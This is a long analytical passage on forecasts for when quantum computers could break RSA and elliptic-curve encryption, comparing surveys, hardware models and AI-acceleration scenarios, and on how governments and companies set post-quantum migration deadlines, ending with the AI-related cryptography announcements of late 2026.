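$$P = w \times P_{\text{surveys}} + (1 - w) \times P_{\text{hardware}}$$

The result is about 8%, or one in twelve, when the weight on the surveys, w, is a quarter, and 24%, or about one in four, when w is three quarters. Together, these results imply that the surveys alone give 32% and the hardware model alone gives roughly zero. The equal weighting they prefer therefore gives half of 32%, which is their estimate of about one in six.

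The hardware model could hardly have given a different result, because even with the fastest value of every input and a requirement of half a million qubits, its formula puts the arrival in the second half of 2035. For 2035, then, the simulation does little except lower the probability taken from the survey. The range from one in twelve to one in four shows how much the answer depends on trust in the experts, but almost nothing about hardware. The fastest case would move to 2032 if the requirement were the 26,000 atoms of Oratomic's ten-day attack on ECC-256, which is outside the model's range.

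Gershteyn and Alber are open about the role of the weighting and disclose that both have owned Bitcoin and Ether, whose holders would welcome a late date. The hardware model affects the result for later years, and a reader who trusts neither method fully can reasonably use the average for those years. For 2035, it is simpler to look at the surveys directly.

### If AI speeds up the research

Trend lines are based on the assumption that research will continue at its past pace. Grover, Haile and colleagues drop that assumption in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum …*, published in August 2026 and revised in November. Three of the paper's four scenarios include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by the end of 2028. In those three, an attack on RSA-2048 becomes more likely than not in 2029, 2030 or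 2031, depending on how much the AGI contributes. In the scenario without AGI, the year is 2032. All the authors work for or advise EnQuanta, which sells quantum-resistant security products.

AI therefore accounts for only three years of the difference from other forecasts, and the assumption about ordinary hardware progress accounts for more. Grover and colleagues say that the number of logical qubits has to grow about a thousandfold, and they take the growth rate from IBM's plan for 2,000 logical qubits by 2033. That plan implies a doubling every seven and a half months, so a thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years and end in 2032. This date mostly follows from IBM's plan. If logical qubits doubled every 18 months instead, the same increase would take until 2041. Growth may well be faster than that, because lower error rates yield more logical qubits from the same number of physical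 ones, but the seven-and-a-half-month doubling time is so far only a company's target.

A second model in the paper produces the published curves. It starts from an imaginary attack that takes centuries in 2026 and treats RSA-2048 as broken once progress has cut this time to a month. Grover and colleagues say that the starting time is a common baseline for the graphs, not an estimate of any real attack. Making it a hundred times longer moves the scenario without AGI from 2032 to 2034, but their sensitivity tests do not vary it. They acknowledge that they chose the model's main settings rather than measuring them. They also acknowledge that they calibrated the two models to agree, so the agreement is not extra evidence for 2032.

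Grover and colleagues also run a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a 95% chance of an attack on RSA-2048 by 2035 even without AGI. Gershteyn and Alber put the chance at one in six. Grover and colleagues attribute the difference to Gershteyn and Alber's use of expert opinion, since their own figure extrapolates hardware alone. This explanation cannot be right, because the expert surveys raise Gershteyn and Alber's figure, which would be roughly zero from their hardware model alone. The two simulations disagree almost completely about hardware because one uses past growth in physical qubits plus a readiness lag and the other uses a company's plan for logical qubits. Running either simulation 40,000 times doesn't show which assumption is better, and Grover and colleagues write that theirs "adds no evidence".

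The AI assumptions also have problems. The text puts AGI at the end of 2028, but the published formula applies its effect from the beginning of that year. Correcting this moves the most aggressive date from mid-2029 to early 2030. In the hardware calculation, AI makes the number of logical qubits grow 1.3 times as fast in the central case and twice as fast in the high one, but Grover and colleagues say they have the least direct evidence that AI helps in this area. Their own rule is to assume no speed-up where nobody has measured one, which would keep the date at 2032.

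The general idea has much stronger support than these numbers. In the contest that Long and colleagues ran, AI agents have already helped cut the resources needed for a key part of the ECC-256 attack by more than half. Grover and colleagues add two cases from ordinary cryptanalysis. In July 2026, an AI model found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and its designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process a day after the announcement. In September, a team at the company Cognition used its AI coding system to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit number, on ordinary graphics processors. The project took about three weeks, which Grover and colleagues estimate was four to eight times faster than usual.

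All these cases involve mathematics or software, so they suggest that AI will first speed up the fall in requirements. In the first row of the table above, the requirement halves every four years and the machine arrives in about 10 years. If AI made the requirement halve every year, the wait would drop to 7 years, with no change in the hardware or the lag. Speeding up the hardware so that qubits doubled every six months would help slightly more, cutting the wait to 6.4 years, but manufacturers would have to make, cool and test each new generation of chips within six months. AI can improve the designs and calibration, and it might shorten the readiness lag, but nobody has measured its effect on how fast a company can build larger machines.

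The AI-dependent scenarios can't be checked against an actual attack until 2029 at the earliest. Their hardware assumption can also be checked that year, when IBM plans to have its machine with 200 logical qubits. If IBM is late, the scenario without AGI will need a later date, and the other three will need a larger contribution from AI to keep theirs.

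## Why do security planners disagree about the date?

Some security planners disagree about when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive. Others disagree about what to do given the odds, though they often sound as if they are arguing about dates. In June 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, suggested that such a machine was 10 to 20 years away. In PostQuantum's *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report*, Ivezic called that estimate much too late but agreed with the GAO about what the government should do. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, argues that people often exaggerate how soon the machine will come, but recommends that organisations adopt post-quantum encryption immediately because attackers are already recording traffic.

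New hardware results can settle an argument about the date. They cannot tell a hospital how much risk to accept.

### Why nobody has factored 21

People who doubt the early dates often point to quantum computers' record at factoring. In 2001 a team at IBM used a quantum device to factor 15. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, found only two later attempts that came close to using Shor's algorithm, one that factored 21 in 2012 and one that failed to factor 35 in 2019. Both relied on a shortcut that requires knowing the factors in advance. With the same shortcut, two qubits can "factor" a 20,000-digit number.

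Larger records depend on specially chosen numbers. In 2024, researchers with a D-Wave machine announced that they had factored ten 2,048-bit numbers, but the two prime factors of each number were only 2 or 6 apart. If x is the number midway between them, their product is

$$N = (x-d)(x+d) = x^2 - d^2$$

where d is 1 or 3. Adding 9 to N gives x² if d is 3 and x² + 8 if d is 1, so an ordinary square root reveals the factors. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program that does this in about 16.5 seconds on a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. They also matched the records for 15 and 21 with an abacus and with a dog named Scribble, who barked three times. Software that generates real RSA keys avoids factors so close together.

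Extrapolating from these records gives absurd dates. Cook (2025), in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, notes that the largest number factored rose from 15 to 21 in a decade, a gain of about half a bit, which puts a 1,024-bit key 20,000 years away. Extrapolating linearly from the numbers themselves, rather than their bit lengths, puts it beyond the heat death of the universe.

Gidney, whose million-qubit estimate is a main reason for concern about RSA-2048, accepts most of the sceptics' facts. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025), he praises the paper with the dog and does not count the 2012 result either. But he argues that 21 is much harder to factor than 15. Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is multiplication that keeps only the remainder after dividing by the number to be factored. For 15, the multipliers can be 2, 4 and then six 1s. Multiplying by 1 takes no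 work, the first multiplication takes almost none because its input is always 1, and multiplying by 4 only requires swapping bits. For 21, the multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and these shortcuts mostly disappear. Gidney's circuit for 21 has 2,405 two-qubit gates, about 115 times as many as the 2001 circuit for 15. Error correction could also require a hundred times as many qubits.

A long wait between factoring 15 and factoring 21 is therefore compatible with steady progress. The two sides broadly agree on what laboratories have done, so their dispute is about the date, and better measurements can settle it.

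### Which milestones would give a warning?

In April 2026 a commenter on Aaronson's blog assumed that quantum computers would take five years to factor each new number, so they would factor 100 in about 2426. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson replied that asking when someone will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for "at least a small nuclear explosion". More useful questions would have been how much uranium and plutonium they had and how much a bomb needed. The equivalent questions today are how often two-qubit gates fail, how low that rate must be for error correction to work, and how many extra qubits error correction needs.

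The analogy works well for the period before error correction. A bomb with too little uranium doesn't explode, and a machine without error correction can't run a long calculation, however many qubits it has. But a small machine with error correction can factor small numbers, whereas a bomb has no comparable intermediate stage. On the steady path that Jaques described, a quantum computer factors 77 in 2032 and breaks RSA-2048 in 2052. The number of qubits doubles about 13 times in those 20 years. If it tripled every year, as in Project Eleven's early scenario, the same growth would take a little over eight years, and better algorithms would shorten that further. Factoring records could therefore give some warning, but perhaps too little for an organisation that needs eight years to migrate and must keep its data secret for ten.

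The comparison also holds only if the project succeeds, which sceptics doubt. By 1943 physicists had already produced a controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago the previous December. The nearest equivalent today is a logical qubit that becomes more reliable as its error-correcting code gets larger, which Google and Quantinuum have demonstrated. Aaronson asks doubters to name which step between today's machines and full error correction on a few thousand qubits will fail.

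Quantum computers could have a problem that nobody has noticed. In a comment on Aaronson's post *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Gidney warned that current experiments make too many ordinary errors to reveal rare ones. Google's main test of the surface code failed about once every thousand rounds. A simpler code had exposed a separate source of errors, at a rate of about one in a million, which the main test could easily have missed. Google attributed these errors to events such as cosmic rays, and reduced them to about one in ten billion by redesigning the chip.

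Gidney therefore plans to declare victory over the sceptics when logical qubits fail about once in a trillion Clifford operations. He puts the chance that some group will achieve this before 2030 above 90%. Quantinuum's record, about five errors per million correction cycles, is far from that rate. If each increase in code size keeps cutting errors twelvefold, it would take a little over six more increases to reach a comparable rate. Reaching it would be especially informative because it would rule out many unknown problems, and it could happen before anyone has enough logical qubits for an attack.

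Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a different test. A third party multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits and discards them, and the quantum team has to recover them without first turning the task into an easier problem. The team must do this for ten products. The test would rule out the tricks that Gutmann and Neuhaus describe, but it would give a late warning. The number of logical qubits needed grows roughly in line with the length of the key, so a machine that could factor 128-bit products would need only about four doublings of its logical qubits to reach RSA-2048.

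Aaronson thinks the important step is factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm on error-corrected qubits, after which RSA-2048 should "merely" be a matter of scaling up. That step would come before the 128-bit test, though the scaling could still take many years. For now, Gidney recommends watching whether larger codes keep getting more reliable and whether machines can continuously replace the atoms they lose.

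### Is the remaining work engineering or discovery?

The consultancy mdrquantum (2026), which sells migration advice, says in *How far away is a quantum computer that can break modern encryption?* that none of the new attack designs meaningfully changes the likely date, although one or two might turn out to have brought it forward by a few months. It argues that hardware companies still need breakthroughs in power, connectivity, noise and manufacturing.

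This is closer to Aaronson's view than it sounds. On 1 April he guessed that the Google and Oratomic papers together would cut "maybe a year" from the time needed to build a machine that can break encryption, though nobody knows how long that is. They disagree mainly about the total time. mdrquantum considers a threat before 2035 unlikely, while Aaronson says he cannot rule out a machine in three or four years.

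People can agree that the remaining work is engineering and requires no new discovery, yet allow very different amounts of time for it. Bill Coish of McGill University, who answered the 2025 survey by Mosca and Piani, described the main limitations as engineering problems, including lost photons, poor connections between superconducting chips and slow operations on atoms. He concluded that someone would probably break RSA within 15 to 20 years. In *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, Forrester also describes the field as having reached "early engineering reality", but it considers useful machines plausible by 2030 and expects the threat to encryption to come sooner as well.

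Planners learn more by asking which parts of a design have already worked. Google's attack on ECC-256 mainly needs many more qubits of roughly today's quality, while the Pinnacle and Oratomic designs also rely on parts that nobody has yet made work at the necessary scale. The new papers therefore demonstrate no new experimental capability, as a commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out, but Aaronson was right that they can still bring the date forward.

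He also argued that people should be as cautious about promising that encryption will remain safe for long as they are about promising useful quantum applications soon. This advice is about which mistake to risk, and it would be good even if the odds had not changed.

A growing number of companies have chosen 2029 as a migration deadline, not as a forecast of when quantum computers will break encryption. Software Engineering Daily's *Cloudfare Quantum Readiness* (2026), an interview with Bas Westerbaan, who leads Cloudflare's migration, reports that many in the industry want full post-quantum security by then. In ITPro's *Google just revised its Q-Day timeline*, Google's Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg call their company's timeline "ambitious" and say they hope to provide clarity and urgency. Even mdrquantum, which doubts the early dates, tells organisations to start assessing their risks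 now.

The consultancy also rejects the idea of a "Q-Day" on which all encryption fails. It expects perhaps five to ten machines at first, each breaking 50 to 100 keys a year. Breaking one key could use more than $100,000 of electricity. These figures are based on Gidney's attack on RSA-2048, which takes most of a week. Google's slower design needs 23 minutes to break an ECC-256 key, so one machine running continuously could break more than 20,000 a year. The calm view is therefore more convincing for most recorded conversations than for valuable signing keys, which even a slow machine could target.

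### Research that nobody can see

A secret project could be ahead of published research. When Mosca and Piani asked how far covert research might shift the timeline, 22 of the 26 experts answered. Most said two years or more, and six said more than three.

These answers describe how large a secret lead could be, not how likely it is. Suppose a forecast gives a 15% chance of a public machine by 2035 and a 24% chance by 2038. If a secret project is certain to be three years ahead, the chance that some machine exists by 2035 is 24%. If there is only a one-in-five chance of such a project, the figure is

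$$0.8 \times 15\% + 0.2 \times 24\% \approx 17\%$$

The correction is small unless there is good reason to believe the secret project exists. It doesn't apply to the survey's own odds, because the survey's main question already covers secret machines.

Most public evidence about covert work concerns funding. In the thread that Bashiri started, Bernstein cited a $2.2 million government grant to the defence contractor Raytheon, which he had listed in a 2012 talk. He also cited a secret $80 million budget at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the *Washington Post* described in 2014. These show that agencies were interested early, but not how much progress they have made.

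A lack of published estimates is even harder to interpret. In December 2025, Aaronson compared the field to nuclear physics at the start of the Second World War. Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner published their explanation of fission in February 1939. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but sent the result only through military channels. Aaronson expected researchers to stop publishing detailed estimates of quantum attacks too, and said they might already have stopped.

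But there would be no news whether a secret project had succeeded or had never existed, so the silence should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds. A sudden drop in publications from leading groups would be better evidence of secret work. So far the opposite has happened, with several detailed attack designs appearing in 2026. Google did withhold its circuit, but BeInCrypto's *5 Quantum Q-Day Takeaways From Top Crypto Security Experts* reports that outsiders rediscovered the attack within two months. Hardware could stay secret for longer, since knowing that a machine exists does not make it much easier to build another.

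Mosca and Piani conclude that it is safer to assume the threat is closer than open publications suggest. This is a sensible planning rule if acting too late would do much more harm than acting too early, but it isn't evidence that the threat is actually closer.

### Valsorda's argument for migrating now

The clearest argument about caution comes from someone who makes no independent forecast. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, admits to not understanding all the physics in the new papers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

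1. Credible experts warn that a code-breaking machine could exist by about 2030.
2. People responsible for others' security must be sure that no such machine will exist by then. It is not enough to doubt that one will.
3. Someone who is not an expert cannot reasonably overrule the experts and put the chance below 1%.
4. Organisations should therefore migrate now, using the methods already available.

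Valsorda adds that the conclusion would hold even if such a machine would most likely not be built in our lifetimes, because users want much better than even odds of being secure. Cryptographers usually demand far better odds than that. A reviewer once objected to one of Valsorda's designs because an attacker who did an enormous amount of work would have a one in 537 million chance of succeeding, and Valsorda agreed.

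The evidence for the first premise is reasonable but indirect. Valsorda cites Google's 2029 deadline, which is not a forecast, and Aaronson's warnings, which draw partly on other people's judgement. Tighter timelines at a recent conference on post-quantum cryptography add some support. Valsorda says papers about an abacus and a dog show a lack of expertise. This is unfair to the papers' account of the factoring records, but those records are a poor reason to rule out a quantum computer that can break encryption by 2030.

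Taken literally, the second premise requires certainty, which nobody can have about 2030. The third premise's 1% standard is more practical, but that premise also needs qualification, because 18 of Mosca and Piani's 32 experts put the five-year chance below 1% in 2024. A planner could cite them, but would need a reason to ignore the other 14. If those 14 gave an average of only 5%, the whole panel's average would be at least 2%. The new attack designs have also appeared since that survey, so putting the chance below 1% is hard to justify without expertise.

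The most serious objection is that the same reasoning would justify almost any expensive precaution. By that reasoning, every company should build its own power station, because nobody can be sure that a severe solar storm will not destroy much of the power grid by 2030. The reasoning can even count against post-quantum cryptography. In *Quantum Y2K*, Cook points to SIKE, a semi-finalist in NIST's competition that someone broke with an hour of computing on a laptop. Nobody can be completely sure that the chosen standards will not be broken too.

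Valsorda does not apply the test to that risk. Signing everything twice, with an old method and a new one, would guard against it, because a forger would have to break both. Valsorda recommends using only the new method, ML-DSA, in most cases, because combining the two would take time and add complexity. This may well be the right choice, since specialists trust the mathematics and the NSA has approved ML-DSA for top-secret information. But Valsorda is accepting a small risk to save time and avoid complexity, and people who want to delay migration can make the same argument.

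The best reply is to make the same comparison for migration. Few disasters have experts in the relevant technology warning that they could happen within several years. If code-breaking machines are coming at all, organisations will have to replace their cryptography eventually, so moving early mostly adds the cost of doing the work sooner, whereas a company may never need a private power station. Moving too late could irreversibly expose secrets. How small a chance justifies migrating still depends on the costs and possible losses, so the 1% figure is not enough on its own.

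The case for acting now is strongest for encryption, where a16z crypto also wants immediate action despite its doubts about early dates. Waiting has more benefits for signatures. The new signatures are much larger, and Cook warns that simply substituting them could make a blockchain's blocks of transactions 100 times bigger. Using a short proof that all the signatures exist could instead make the blocks smaller than they are now, but such designs take time.

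Valsorda had drafted an article recommending that encryption be changed immediately and the remaining time be used to redesign systems for larger signatures. The draft became obsolete when the target moved from 2035 to 2029. Some hardware may miss the new target anyway, because Valsorda has heard of no progress in replacing the keys built into the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors. An equally cautious planner who is confident that no quantum computer will be able to break encryption before 2035 could still follow the original plan. Planners therefore disagree about what to do about signatures largely because they disagree about the date.

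### Who benefits from an early or late date?

Many people who publish dates have something to gain from them. An early date helps a hardware company attract investors and a migration vendor find customers. Consultancies benefit when clients pay attention to the subject. Forrester announced a new lead analyst for quantum computing in the same post as its earlier timeline, and Shaw's public summary tells readers how to get the full report from the firm. Investors in cryptocurrency, such as a16z, would prefer a late date.

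Government agencies have mixed incentives. An early date can help an agency that protects networks argue for a larger budget, while a late date lets a government spread the cost of migration over more years. An agency that intercepts foreign communications benefits if its targets migrate slowly. Google builds quantum computers, sells cloud services and has to protect its own users, so no single interest explains its position.

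An early forecast can also justify building a code-breaking quantum computer faster. In April 2026, Aaronson reported that leading quantum companies had no plans to slow down to give security teams more time. The companies argue that someone will build the machine anyway, and that mostly American companies should do so openly before Chinese or Russian intelligence does so in secret. Aaronson asked whether this argument was suspiciously convenient, and a company that wants to build quickly does have a reason to believe that a rival will soon succeed.

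A company's incentives don't show that its claims are false, and they matter least when outsiders can check the work. Aaronson thinks IonQ has badly misled governments about the uses of quantum computers, for example by suggesting that the machines would not "hallucinate" as AI does because they are deterministic. But Gamble and Roetteler's improved attack on ECC-256 also came from IonQ, and specialists can check its gate count without trusting the company. They can't check a promised delivery date until much later, so a company's incentives matter far more there.

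Commercial interests don't explain many of the disagreements either. Ivezic and mdrquantum both sell advice on migration, but Ivezic forecasts a machine around 2030 and mdrquantum thinks one is unlikely before 2035. *No warning shot*, from the security vendor Arqit, says that everything relying on the old cryptography will lose its protection at once, whereas mdrquantum expects a few slow machines that will, for years, threaten only the most valuable targets.

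Both companies nevertheless tell customers to start preparing now. A vendor has reason to say this whatever the date, so the advice is weak evidence of when the machine will arrive. A vendor that plays down alarming news gives up an easy sales pitch, so its view of the 2026 papers deserves slightly more weight, though a calm tone may also appeal to customers who are tired of hype.

People on both sides have been accused of self-interest. After Aaronson criticised IonQ, an investor in the company suggested that he was trying to profit from a fall in its share price. When he wrote about the Google and Oratomic papers a few months later, commenters dismissed the papers as marketing. Neither accusation helps establish how many qubits an attack needs or how soon anyone can build them.

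## How do governments and companies choose a migration deadline?

Two organisations can accept the same forecast and still be right to choose different deadlines for replacing their cryptography, because one may have more to lose from finishing late and the other may have to pay more to finish early. Valsorda's standard, a chance below 1%, leaves out both differences. Weather forecasters have a simple rule that includes them, for decisions such as whether to salt a road before a possible frost.

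### When the odds justify the cost

Suppose that migrating early costs an extra C, and that an organisation loses L if a code-breaking quantum computer arrives before it has finished. If the chance of that is p, waiting costs pL on average. Migrating early is worth it when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

C is only the extra cost of migrating by the early date, such as overtime or equipment thrown away before it wears out.

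If L is 100, the threshold is 5% when C is 5 and 30% when C is 30. The table applies both thresholds to four published forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance of a machine | If C = 5 | If C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershteyn and Alber | about 17% by 2035 | migrate early | wait |
| Mosca and Piani's panel | 28–49% by 2035 | migrate early | unclear |
| Drake | 50% by 2032 | migrate early | migrate early |
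| Grover and colleagues, without AGI | 95% by 2035 | migrate early | migrate early |

An organisation with the 5% threshold can ignore the dispute about dates. Even 8%, the lowest figure Gershteyn and Alber get by changing the weight they give to experts, is above that threshold. Only their hardware model on its own, which gives roughly zero for 2035, would justify waiting. For an organisation with the 30% threshold, the decision depends on which forecast it uses, and the survey's range is not enough to decide.

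The chance of the machine arriving also has to cover the right years. If a company could replace its signatures by the end of 2030 or by the end of 2035, the earlier date helps only if the machine arrives in between, because a machine in 2029 would arrive before either date. Gershteyn and Alber put the chance of arrival by about 2032 at 10%, so the chance for 2031–2035 alone is between 7% and 17%. The figures in the table are therefore somewhat too high for signatures.

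These figures are too low for long-lived secrets. If the same company sends messages that must stay secret for ten years, its last vulnerable message under the later plan will remain sensitive until the end of 2045. Any machine built before then would expose messages that the earlier plan would have protected. Gershteyn and Alber's chance of a machine by that date is just under 50%, which is above even the 30% threshold. L should be smaller if the machine arrives late, though, because a machine at the end of 2044 would expose only one year of messages, and those would no longer need to be secret after another year.

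L also depends on whose losses are counted. A hospital bears only part of its patients' losses if their records leak, so its threshold will be higher than one that counts all of those losses. This is a good reason for governments to set deadlines instead of letting each organisation choose its own.

### From a threshold to a year

An organisation can use the same rule to choose a year by applying it one year at a time. Suppose it could replace its signatures by the end of 2035 without rushing. Finishing one year earlier costs 1 unit, and each of the four years before that adds 2, 3, 4 and 5 units in turn, because a shorter project wastes more. L is again 100.

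In Gershteyn and Alber's forecast, the chance that quantum computers can break encryption rises from 10% by 2032 to about 17% by 2035, or about 2.3 percentage points a year. Each year of delay therefore costs about 2.3 units on average. Moving the deadline from 2035 to 2034 costs 1 unit and moving it from 2034 to 2033 costs 2, so both moves are worth it. Moving it from 2033 to 2032 costs 3 units, more than the 2.3 it saves, so the deadline is the end of 2033.

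Drake gives a 10% chance that a quantum computer will be able to break encryption by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2032. On those odds, finishing in 2030 instead of 2035 costs 15 units and avoids an expected loss of at least 40, so the deadline is 2030 or earlier. An organisation that trusts Gershteyn and Alber, whose median is near 2046, finishes 13 years before that, in about 2033. Both deadlines fall before the year in which the machine will probably arrive.

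A single deadline for a whole organisation is also too crude, because the cost C differs so much between tasks. Listing every place where a company uses public-key cryptography costs little, and the company will need the list whatever happens, so the threshold for making one is close to zero. By contrast, replacing a key built into a chip may mean replacing the chip.

C is lowest when equipment is bought. NSA (2026) warns buyers that some devices keep the same signature methods for their whole working lives, so buying them without quantum-resistant protection can lead to costly replacement later. A controller bought in 2027 to last ten years will still be checking signatures in 2037. A sensible plan therefore sets an earlier deadline for new equipment than for old.

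### The main deadlines

Most official plans end in 2030, 2031 or 2035, while the company targets are earlier.

| Plan | Dates | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | federal agencies |
| NIST report, October 2026 | deprecate old methods after 2030, disallow them after 2035 | federal agencies; guidance for others |
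| NSA's CNSA 2.0 | new purchases from 1 January 2027, old equipment replaced by the end of 2030 | owners and suppliers of national security systems |
| UK, 2025 | highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 | nobody; it is guidance |
| EU, 2025 | high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by the end of 2035 | nobody; it is a recommendation to member states |
| Canada, 2025 | high priorities by the end of 2031, the rest by the end of 2035 | federal departments |
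| Australia | stop using the old methods by the end of 2030 | government bodies; guidance for others |
| Google and Cloudflare | 2029 | the companies themselves |

The executive order is one of the strictest general government plans. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the mandatory federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 for key establishment. The deadline for signatures is 2031. Putting key establishment first makes sense because attackers can already record encrypted traffic and decrypt it once they have a capable quantum computer.

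NIST published the final version of its timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October, after almost two years as a draft. Anyone who accepts the risk may still use a deprecated method, but a disallowed one is no longer acceptable under NIST's standards. The draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030, including RSA-2048 but not ECC-256. As Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the final version covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size.

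EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that the document also includes the federal milestones for 2030 and 2031. An agency that meets them will finish at least four years before NIST disallows the quantum-vulnerable methods. The 2035 date therefore matters mainly outside the federal government. NIST (2026) offers the timetable to technology providers and other organisations to use in their own planning.

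The NSA's rules, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, cover systems that handle classified or military information. They bind only suppliers that want to sell products for those systems, but a manufacturer may follow them for all its customers to avoid making two versions of the same router.

Governments and companies base their deadlines mostly on how exposed their systems are and how long the migration will take. The NSA stresses recorded traffic and hardware that is hard to update. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants an orderly, unrushed migration, and the EU sorts systems by risk so that the most exposed ones migrate first. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google moved its deadline to 2029 in March, and that most people had held to 2030 until then.

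These dates look more like round numbers and political compromises than results of a calculation, but we can work out which assumptions would justify them. On Gershteyn and Alber's forecast, moving the deadline for signatures from 2035 to 2030 is worthwhile only if the extra cost is less than 7–17% of the loss it could prevent. On the survey's higher odds, a government could justify spending much more to move early. An official who finds 2030 too early may therefore disagree with the forecast for quantum computers, or may instead disagree about the cost of moving early or the size of the loss.

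### What haste can break

An organisation that rushes its migration can install good cryptography incorrectly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, warns that a mistake made while rushing to change keys or ciphers endangers secrets more than the theoretical attack Anthropic had just published. Ordinary attackers can exploit such a mistake immediately, without a quantum computer.

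*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a post by a privacy and security researcher, also considers the disruption a migration could cause. Soghoian fears another upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 bug, without the years of planning and testing that preceded it, and cites a recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of what can go wrong when networks change. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents stock exchanges and clearing houses, has asked regulators to keep the pace of migration proportionate. Its members are especially exposed because a failed update at a clearing house can stop trading for everyone who depends on it.

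The risk of mistakes belongs in C. Suppose that hurrying costs 5 units and also brings a 10% chance of a flaw as damaging as a broken cipher. The early date then costs

$$5 + 0.10 \times 100 = 15$$

and the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. Gershteyn and Alber's 17% barely passes. With a 25% chance of such a flaw, the threshold is 30%, and the forecasts split again. The percentages are illustrations, but they show that an organisation can be sure the threat is serious and still lose by rushing.

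This is a stronger argument against short projects than against early ones. With a 2033 deadline, an organisation that starts in 2027 has six years to test its work, compared with two years if it starts in 2031. Early starters also find out sooner which suppliers are late.

Ryan's advice to "do nothing" was for people who already use the new standards and were wondering whether to abandon them. It does not support keeping RSA for longer. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, also distinguished between groups in a statement that Otto quotes. He wanted organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up, but asked for "a measured approach" from most others.

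### The announcements of 30 November to 5 December 2026

In one week, AI companies and US agencies gave organisations a reason to doubt the new cryptography and then told them to adopt it faster.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published mathematical results on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie most of NIST's new standards. Unreleased versions of its AI model Claude had found a new way to attack them with a quantum computer. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the company saw no real-world risk to present security. But Anthropic also said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

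The attack works on structured lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and calculations faster. The best practical attacks ignore this pattern and treat a structured lattice like any other. Anthropic's method exploits it. A group of outside cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier and published its view the same day, as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For lattices made of a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, the group gives a running time that grows roughly as

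$$n^{c \log_2 n} = 2^{c(\log_2 n)^2}$$

where c is a constant. When n doubles from 256 to 512, (log<sub>2</sub> n)² goes from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only 27%. For the older attacks it roughly doubles. The new attack must therefore win once the blocks are large enough.

ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard, and ML-DSA, the main signature standard, do not use large blocks. Both keep n at 256 and reach higher security by adding more blocks. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break their smallest versions. Trying every 128-bit key takes only 2<sup>128</sup> steps, and that is already out of reach. The group expects others to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether an improvement would make these standards easier to break.

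Some of Anthropic's other results were reassuring. The company found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. However, CIRG mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time on structured lattices. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

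On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited the existing concern about quantum computers and added a new reason, that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The NSA did not name the companies or the cryptography.

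The same day, NSA officials, the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The two messages are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit for several years is still urgent when the migration takes eight years. But many readers presumably saw only one of the messages.

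Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) urges organisations to speed up the migration "as soon as possible" but gives no date. The other signatories are Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That evening, NIST (2026) published a short statement. According to Soghoian, NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research reported by Anthropic. It told organisations to accelerate their plans aggressively, starting with high-risk systems, and promised that a stricter timetable would soon replace the one finalised five weeks earlier.

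In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are not publishing their methods. Both brought their own migrations forward "from several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner.

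### A threat that may not need a quantum computer

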